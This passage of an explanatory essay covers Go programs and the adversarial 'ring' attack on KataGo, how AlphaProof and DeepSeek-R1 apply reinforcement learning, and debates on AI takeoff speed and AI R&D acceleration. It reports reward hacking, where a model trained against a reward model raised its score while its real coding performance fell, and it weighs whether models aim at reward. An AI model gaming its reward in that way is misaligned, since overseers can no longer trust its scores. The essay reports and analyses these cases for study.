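One objection is that the contest was unfair to KataGo, because the adversary trained for over 2,200 GPU-days against a target that could not adapt. A commenter in the same discussion compared this to querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, and doubted that using the line would count as beating Carlsen. Many players and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited these weaknesses.

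KataGo remains extremely strong against opponents who don't use such an attack. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin's turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points by keeping the position under control and protecting his early lead. He won the third, a similarly quiet game, by 11.5 points, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the handicap shows how far ahead the organizers thought KataGo was.

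The objection about access applies more to finding the weakness than to using it. The researchers needed a copy of KataGo to play against for months, but Pelrine needed only the resulting game records. The method also worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against, so an attacker could practise on a public program and then use what worked against a private one. Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the rings, could beat KataGo even after giving it nine extra stones, though Shin, the best player in the world, had needed two extra stones to beat it in a match.

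## What carries over from Go to other problems

Superhuman Go programs have weaknesses even at Go, which suits their training method better than most other problems do. In May 2017, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's essay *AlphaGo, in context* listed seven advantages the method had in Go. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero that October, Karpathy added a note that 95% of the essay still applied. The table compares each advantage with programs that lacked it.

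| What Go provides | Programs that lacked it | Is it still necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules and no chance | MuZero learned a model of the game; TD-Gammon coped with dice | No |
| Full information | AlphaStar and the poker programs | No |
| A few hundred distinct actions | AlphaStar, with about 10^26 per step | Not for learning, but AlphaGo's kind of search relies on it |
| A perfect simulator | MuZero searched with a learned model | Not for looking ahead, but MuZero still practised in the real game software |
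| Short games | AlphaStar, with thousands of steps per game | No, though long tasks make training expensive |
| An exact and quick score | None of these programs | Yes, for training on this scale |
| Many human games | AlphaGo Zero | Not in board games, but AlphaStar relied on them |

No program lacked all seven at once. AlphaStar lacked full information and short games, but it had an exact score and could play as many games as DeepMind could pay for. A robot arm has neither advantage, since it practises in real time and someone has to judge whether it did the job well. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) notes that DeepMind was also lucky that a Go board is a grid, which let it use convolutional networks that already worked well on images.

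The exact score has been the hardest condition to do without, which helps explain why researchers turned to mathematics and programming after games. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests. Researchers call a reward computed this way, without human judgement, a verifiable reward.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's learning method with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

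A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction". Proving a theorem is therefore like playing a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and the player wins by completing a proof that Lean accepts. The language model suggests tactics, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores where they lead.

A proof by induction splits into two smaller proofs that must both succeed, a feature with no counterpart in Go. AlphaProof's search gives such a split the score of its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system. An average would be misleading, because the whole proof fails if either part is impossible, however easy the other is.

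Mathematics also has no opponent. In Go, self-play keeps the difficulty right because the opponent improves at the same rate as the program. AlphaProof needed another source of suitably difficult problems, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The resulting training set contained 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's summary of the 2025 *Nature* paper on AlphaProof.

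A faulty translation does little harm in training. It produces a different problem, which may be false, but AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checks either attempt exactly. AlphaProof then trains its language model on each verified proof, which improves later searches.

AlphaProof trained on millions of problems over several weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. People translated the six contest problems by hand, because a mistranslated problem would have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong thing. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

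Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with contestants favors the systems in one respect, because students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof used that time for training as well as search. It generated variations of the contest problem, proved those it could, and learned from them until it found a full solution.

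This is strong evidence that AlphaGo's method works outside games, for problems that can be expressed in Lean. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* paper noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable answers

Few people write in Lean, and most questions have no formal version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a looser approach that checks only the final answer. Its first model, *DeepSeek-R1*'s R1-Zero, began as a language model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of one. Training then repeated these steps:

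1. Draw 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each, with its reasoning before the final answer.
3. Score each answer by fixed rules. A correct final answer, or code that passes its tests, earns a reward, and so does following the required format.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the others for the same question.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average answers become more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

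The comparison in step 4 gives each answer an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 rewards for that question. This is REINFORCE with a baseline, plus limits on how far each update can shift the policy. Leaving aside the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing, just as wrong codes teach nothing about a lock.

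Actor–critic methods use a value network, but DeepSeek left it out. A long answer often contains a false start that the model later corrects, so it is hard to predict from a partial answer whether the final one will be right.

R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The training used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. That excludes the cost of training the base model R1-Zero started from.

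The answers also grew longer. Words that suggest checking or backtracking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common, although nobody had rewarded them. "Wait" became much more frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as something the model developed on its own, but it had doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and accuracy jumped at the same point. Some of the change may be due to the higher limit.

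Despite its name, R1-Zero is more like the AlphaGo that beat Lee than AlphaGo Zero. It skipped the usual step of imitating worked solutions, but its base model had learned from human text that included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Before reinforcement learning began, the model already solved about one in six contest problems.

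R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, rewards for helpfulness and about 800,000 supervised training samples. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%. Its AIME score barely changed, and its score on a Chinese mathematics olympiad fell from 88.1% to 78.8%, so the readable style may have reduced its ability somewhat.

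### One reward for thousands of tokens

R1-Zero's training gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer of 10,000 tokens contains one decisive insight and a long detour, training makes both more likely. AlphaGo Zero's training is far more specific because a search supplies a separate target for every move.

Jang explains the difference to Dwarkesh Patel with an example. Two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51. If the extra win came from one good move found by chance, a method that imitates the winner's moves has one useful example among thousands of moves it learns nothing from. The method needs millions of games for the useful signal to add up.

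Patel adds an argument about information. Suppose the right next word has a probability *p* under the model. A label reveals it and provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A learner that guesses and hears only "right" or "wrong" gets, on average,

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

bits per guess. At *p* = 0.5, both give one bit. At *p* = 1/100,000, roughly the chance of guessing one word from a large vocabulary, the label gives 16.6 bits and the guess about 0.00018. Reward is therefore a reasonable teacher for a model that sometimes succeeds and a hopeless one for a model that almost never does. This is a good reason to train on human text first.

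AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem without human data because it didn't depend on rare successes. Every game had a winner, and search could usually improve on even a weak network's choices, giving the network better moves to learn from.

Researchers have tried to use tree search with language models, but it has not carried over easily. AlphaGo's selection rule counts how often the search has visited each move. A language model has so many ways to continue a paragraph that it will almost never produce the same thought twice, so these counts are of little use. It is also hard to judge halfway through an argument whether it is succeeding. AlphaProof partly avoids both difficulties because Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after each tactic. Patel suggests that language models already do something similar to tree search when they abandon a failing approach and try another within a single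 answer. Jang agrees that they reason somewhat like humans without an explicit tree, but thinks some form of search could still return for ordinary language.

### New ability or better reliability

If reward can only strengthen answers a model already produces, RL may add less than the rise in test scores suggests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct.

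With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

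A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. It will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts at each. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its single-attempt average has risen from 2% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two, however often it tries.

AlphaGo's designers had faced a similar trade-off. Their search worked better with the imitation network's varied suggestions than with those of the stronger RL network.

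Lucky guesses can't explain the whole result. The pattern also held on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on the hardest AIME problems, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

The result is harder to interpret as a limit on RL in general. Given unlimited attempts, a network with random weights would eventually play a superhuman game of Go, yet AlphaGo Zero's training did more than make the network more reliable. Yue and colleagues' finding is informative because their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. The finding applies to the models and training runs they tested, which were much smaller than R1-Zero's.

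Longer training can produce a different result. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. RL increased the share of problems solved within 128 attempts only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do.

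That condition explains much of the disagreement. Problems that are too easy only strengthen existing habits, and problems that are too hard produce no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that RL can take a model beyond its base if training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. A model that masters one level may start to succeed occasionally at the next, and RL can then reinforce those successes. The evidence so far suggests that RL can add ability, but that short training runs on a fixed set of problems often don't.

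Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems the small model could solve. In their example, the stronger model was R1. Their result doesn't establish whether the ability R1 passed on came from reinforcement learning or from R1's much larger base model.

### Self-play for language models

People can write only so many training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one language model both invent programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved. For any other puzzle, the reward was 1 minus its success rate at solving it, so a puzzle solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. Like an equal opponent in Go, this rule keeps the challenge near the model's level.

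*SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu, Guertler and colleagues, stays closer to AlphaGo by having language models play simple zero-sum games against themselves, including noughts and crosses and a poker game with a three-card deck. The models' scores on mathematics tests improved, even though the games contained no mathematics questions. AlphaZero never showed this kind of transfer, since its chess training did not improve its shogi.

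Both experiments began with models already trained on large amounts of human text. The games in *SPIRAL* are too simple to contain the mathematics in the tests, so the models probably learned to use their existing knowledge more carefully. Neither experiment reproduced what AlphaGo Zero did, which was to start with random weights and become far stronger than human players.

### When the reward is only a proxy

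Even a verifiable reward can fail to measure what its designers want. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. In mathematics, the checker compared only the final answer. Yue and colleagues looked at six very hard AIME problems that an RL-trained model had answered correctly, and found that it had produced at least one sound solution for only four of them. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because it had no good way to judge them, whereas AlphaProof uses Lean to check its proofs.

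Rewards for helpfulness are weaker still, since no rule can compute them. DeepSeek trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a language model acting as judge would prefer. When DeepSeek trained against this reward for too long, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. Like the boat in CoastRunners, the model had found a way to score well without doing the task. To prevent this, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage.

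These cases show that models exploit faulty rewards, but they don't show whether a model aims at reward as such. Turner had argued that training need not produce that aim, while Christiano had argued that it would tend to. DeepSeek's result fits either view, because a model that had picked up habits that happened to score well could give the same answers as one that was trying to score well. One test would be to tell the model that its grader now rewarded different answers. A model that aimed at reward would change its answers, while one that ran on habit would not. The question hardly mattered for AlphaGo, because it could earn the reward only by winning.

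### Reinforcement learning's share in mathematics

After AlphaProof's silver medal, an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, Hassabis wrote in March 2026. He added that Google DeepMind had since applied it to harder, open-ended problems in science and engineering. The company's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which searches for more efficient algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that nearly all neural networks depend on.

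RL's contribution is clearest in the older systems. R1-Zero's AIME score rose about fivefold with the same base model, so the increase came from RL, whether RL added ability or made existing ability more reliable. AlphaProof's training method is also public and is clearly based on AlphaZero's.

Estimates of RL's contribution to newer models are mostly inferences from these earlier cases. Hassabis describes the approach behind Gemini's gold-medal result as "inspired by AlphaGo", but doesn't say how much of the result came from RL. Measuring that would require a comparison like DeepSeek's, testing a base model on the same problems before and after RL.

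## What the Go result says about the speed of AI progress

AlphaGo beat Fan, a professional of modest rank, in October 2015 and Lee only five months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had long warned that AI might improve too fast for people to respond, saw this as a small preview of what more general systems could do. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. The two had been arguing since 2008 about a scenario called "foom", in which a single AI system improves within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Hanson thought this possible but unlikely, and expected AI to advance through many small improvements by many teams.

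### Yudkowsky's reading of the match

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, argued during AlphaGo's third game against Lee that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. DeepMind had not worked with the firms that sold Go programs. Apart from tree search, it mostly started from scratch, using few of the refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. Hanson had expected AI developers to trade specialized components as the technology matured, but DeepMind had not needed to.

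Yudkowsky also argued that human ability covers only a narrow part of the possible range, so an improving program soon passes through it. He joked that programs had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January". A 3–2 score would have surprised him most, because DeepMind had fixed the date in advance and was unlikely to reach exactly Lee's level by then. The actual score of 4–1 only weakly supports his argument, since a five-game match between two equal players would end 4–1 or 5–0 about 37.5% of the time.

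The human range looks narrower or wider depending on where one starts measuring. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies trends in AI. The group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, also 49 years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. But AlphaGo's wins over Fan and Ke were only 19 months apart. Programs climbed slowly from beginner to strong amateur, which favours Hanson, then rose through the professional ranks as quickly as Yudkowsky suggested.

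Yudkowsky also claimed that superior play doesn't have to look superior. Professionals had judged the position even in games that AlphaGo was probably already winning. He thought the games illustrated that people facing something smarter may not know they have lost until the end. He didn't think AlphaGo was hiding its strength, since it probably had no model of human opponents. He also thought that anyone who believed they had spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume the mistake was their own.

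Then Lee won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky wrote in an added note that this had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He suggested that a program could be superhuman in most respects and still have flaws a person could learn to exploit, and that this stage might last longer than he had thought. The ring attack, which let an amateur beat KataGo years later, supported the note over the original essay.

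### AlphaGo Zero and the discarded knowledge

In October 2017, Yudkowsky made a stronger case in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Hanson had argued that AI would progress slowly because it needs the vast store of knowledge people have built up. Players had developed their knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge and played better than the versions that had first trained on human games.

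The design had also become simpler, and training took only days. Yudkowsky thought this showed that AI could make very fast gains even without improving itself, although self-improvement had been the core of his argument for foom. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, which was faster than even he had expected.

Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he argued that if general AI had to be slow, specific to each field and dependent on parts from many companies, a narrow system like AlphaGo should have shown the same limits. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system where a program can practise against itself, while the real world has many facts that nobody can learn that way. But people pass those facts on to one another, so the objection assumes that an AI could not absorb them quickly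 too. Yudkowsky wanted sceptics to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered in 2016 that a small, secretive team can often improve one product, and that a single innovation sometimes improves it a lot, although most of the value comes from many small improvements. A country's economy combines thousands of products, so even a big advance in one barely changes the total, and a country that stopped sharing ideas with others would fall behind. He thought a Go program was like a product in scope, while AGI was closer to a nation because it would need competence across nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. Broad software, such as an operating system with its many tools, usually takes large teams that build on one another's work. Even if one small team had produced a sudden leap in Go, that would not clearly be unusual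 for a software product, and it would be weak evidence about AGI.

In his 2017 reply to the AlphaGo Zero post, Hanson noted that computers have long used simple, general methods to sort lists and fit statistical models better than any person could. He counted AlphaGo Zero among these tools and praised its developers, but he saw no reason to think it was the last tool that AGI would need. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He therefore considered one more simple tool weak evidence either way, and thought the complexity of the broadest systems, including the human brain, would be better evidence.

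The scope argument fits AlphaGo well, because the program could only play Go, and AlphaZero had to start again from random weights for each new game. The complexity argument fits less well, because earlier Go programs were the kind of complicated combination that Hanson described, and a simpler system replaced them. He might have expected the more detailed programs to win, but their defeat didn't show that simpler systems would also win in broader fields.

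### What would have changed Hanson's mind

In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. He argued that one big advance in AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often advances of each size occur, just as one big earthquake should hardly change the estimate for earthquakes, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 40% of research areas would see a jump as large as Go's if AI progress is generally jumpy, and 10% if it is generally steady. A jump in Go then multiplies the odds in favour of "jumpy" by 4, and an independent second jump raises the factor to 16. But each area without a jump multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Go plus four steady areas gives a factor of about 0.8, which would slightly favour "steady". People who cite only Go leave out the areas that get no attention because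 they had no sudden jump.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best chess programs' ratings rose in an almost straight line, with one small jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress.

Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If a few huge advances dominated machine learning, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He expected no such pattern, because citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. But that uniformity also weakens the test, because citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its advance. The distribution would then look the same whether a field advanced in large jumps or small steps. Hanson added this possibility to his post, though he thought it unlikely.

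In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a "lump", but said it was in line with the previous 70 years of advances in computing. He could change his view if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, especially evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their design. He still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

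### How far Go ran ahead of its trend

Paul Christiano later became the main defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version that will already transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden rise to very powerful AI.

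Yudkowsky replied that a gradual build-up of technology can still produce a sudden change in results. In a September 2021 exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that AlphaGo added little to all the AI technology before it, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

A week later, in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to measure how far ahead of its earlier trend Go had moved. He put earlier progress at about 200 Elo points per year. The strongest version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, equal to 16 years of progress at that rate. That gain had taken about five years, so Go was 11 years ahead. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to faster hardware during play, and suspected that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences between very strong programs. But he also thought he had undercounted elsewhere, and his best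 guess was that Go was about 10 years ahead.

Christiano estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five handicap stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier. Go programs had usually gained about one stone per year, so this version was close to the trend, even though its win came as a surprise. AlphaGo Zero then gained roughly eight more stones. Most of the departure from the trend therefore came after the Fan match, as DeepMind improved the method and eventually stopped training on human games.

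Yudkowsky objected that someone might have chosen handicap stones in hindsight because they made the graph look smooth. Christiano answered that his stones were a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he relied on dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

A ten-year jump is large by historical standards. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts researchers had verified only about five cases, across all technologies, of a single advance that equaled more than ten years. Go is a borderline case because its ten years of progress were spread over several versions of AlphaGo.

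Money and hardware explain part of the break, as Brundage had suggested before the Lee match. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Go programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs against Fan. But AlphaGo Zero needed only 4 TPUs to play, so hardware during matches can't explain most of its lead. Training was expensive, and no earlier Go project had a comparable budget or team.

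Christiano's main point was that DeepMind could make rapid progress because hardly anyone had put serious resources into Go before. He expected jumps to become rarer as a field attracts more people and money, because competitors find the easy improvements first. The size of the jump in Go favours Yudkowsky's view, but its cause fits Christiano's account. The result would suggest a jump to AGI only if AGI came from a similarly neglected area of research.

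### Neglected corners and crowded fields

Christiano and Yudkowsky tested this idea on a new case in November 2021. EfficientZero, a program built on MuZero's method, learned Atari games from about two hours of play and scored nearly three times as high as the previous best program with that much practice. Yudkowsky thought this might contradict Christiano's view, since DeepMind had put a lot of work into MuZero. Christiano replied that few people had tried to learn Atari from so little play, and that combining two published methods would already have beaten the record. He would have given such a jump at least a 10% chance.

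Christiano said that a big application of AI would count against his view if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He would have been very surprised, for example, if the Atari result had turned out to be the key to making robots work. Yudkowsky answered that AGI itself might emerge from a line of research that few people had pursued.

So far it has not. The most general systems are language models, and they come from the most crowded part of the field. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This favours Christiano's view, though it can't rule out a surprise from elsewhere.

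### Simple designs, with human knowledge

The simplicity of AlphaGo Zero has carried over to a large extent to broader systems, namely language models. One type of network, trained to predict text, can write programs, translate, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about medicine, although nobody built a separate component for each task. Yudkowsky has since said that he was surprised by how little design such general systems needed. On this point the evidence favours him over Hanson, who had expected breadth to require many specialized parts.

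The other half of the AlphaGo Zero result, learning without human games, did not carry over to language models. They all start from an enormous amount of human writing, including DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Accumulated human knowledge turned out to be as important as Hanson had said, but a model can absorb it in months of training, a possibility Yudkowsky had warned sceptics not to rule out.

A simple design doesn't have to produce sudden progress either. AI Impacts considers the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would cause a leap. If researchers already have that algorithm and mainly lack computing power, progress could be fairly steady as hardware improves. Language models have mostly developed this way, improving as companies trained larger ones on more data. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the design of general systems, but Christiano was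 closer about the pace of progress toward them.

### How long a lead lasts

DeepMind had a large lead in Go, but it was brief because the company published its method and others had reproduced it by 2019. Yudkowsky noted in 2016 that DeepMind was willing to publish because the fate of the world did not depend on Go, so others might not catch up as quickly if the secret were more valuable.

No company has a lead in general AI systems like the one DeepMind had in Go. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available in 2026. This is closer to Hanson's view than to a foom, although he envisioned a broad economy with far more AI suppliers than this handful of companies.

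AI that helps build better AI could change this, because a leading company would have the best AI to help it extend its lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that this process has begun. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

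Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines many tests into one score, gave a similar figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump at the release of a model called Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Even if it was a jump, it equaled well under a year of progress at the earlier rate, compared with about ten years in Go.

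A separate estimate is based on the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Coding is also only one part of research, and higher output per researcher may not speed up progress by as much, because experiments still need computing power.

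These findings count heavily against Hanson's 2019 expectation of a century or more. They help less in choosing between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both expected AI to speed up AI research. Christiano had sketched a path on which AI's output doubles once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three. A twofold speed-up that outsiders can measure while people still run the research resembles the beginning of that path. Yudkowsky doubted that a slow acceleration would have to last for years before a very fast one, but he never claimed that there would be no acceleration beforehand.

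The figures also do not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, progress on the index sped up by only 1.4 times, against 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Each figure compares a group with its own past, so subtracting one from the other does not show that Anthropic gains half a year on the rest every year. Todd suggests that part of Anthropic's rise could be catching up, because its models had previously lagged on the index.

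General AI differs most sharply from Go in what companies publish. DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. If such information would help competitors as much as the redactions imply, leads in general AI could last longer than DeepMind's lead in Go, and outsiders would find it harder to judge their size.

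## Whether learning from reward is enough for general intelligence

AlphaZero's training rewarded only the results of games, yet the program learned openings, tactics and endgames together. Some of its developers think a similar process could produce general intelligence. Their critics think Go lacks most of the difficulties that a general intelligence would face, because it has exact rules and a single aim, and allows unlimited practice.

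### The hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in some environment, meaning that they help the agent get as much reward as it can. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimize its hunger still needs sight to pick good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves, though it isn't rewarded for these abilities themselves.

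The reward can be trivial if the environment is rich enough. In another of their examples, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

Their main example is AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had treated openings, local tactics and endgames as separate problems and then struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together from wins and losses, so it had no separate solutions to combine.

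Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. This is easier to test than their hypothesis, since one can describe almost any behaviour as maximizing some reward. They say they mean something stronger than that: abilities will arise from rewards nobody designed to produce them. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), still called the idea "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that they offered no specific evidence for it. He has a point, because a defender can blame any failure on the agent being too weak or its environment too simple. The conjecture at least predicts that someone will build such an agent, but it gives no date.

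### Human data as a ceiling

By 2025 language models, which were first trained on human text, could do far more kinds of work than AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton (2025) accept this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that RL had succeeded in closed problems with exact rewards but had not extended to open-ended ones, while human text offered examples of an enormous variety of tasks. In their view, the shift to learning from human text let AI do more kinds of tasks, but AI lost the ability to discover things for itself.

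Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can learn only so much by imitating people. The best human data is running out, and it doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Human judges also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert rates its ideas before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn to prefer a good idea that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who ate the cake rather than an expert who only read the recipe.

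They also imagine an AI that learned to reason from the people of a thousand years ago. It might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, while one that learned from the people of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. To get further, people had to run experiments and revise their ideas.

The best evidence in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. This shows that a system can go beyond human examples when a computer can check each attempt. It is weaker evidence for the paper's other proposals, such as rewarding a science agent for lower carbon dioxide levels, because those levels respond slowly to any action and have many causes.

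### Two companies

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round, at a $5 billion valuation. Three of its six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning.

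*Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls Ineffable Intelligence an "anti-LLM" developer (an LLM is a large language model) and says it plans to build "superlearners". *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product" when it agreed to rent the computing power in June. The funding therefore shows confidence in Silver but is little evidence of whether the idea works. AlphaStar is also an awkward precedent, since it relied heavily on human games.

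Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes their argument that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations always need updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab's plan also differs from AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator and stopped learning when its training ended.

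### What the designers built in

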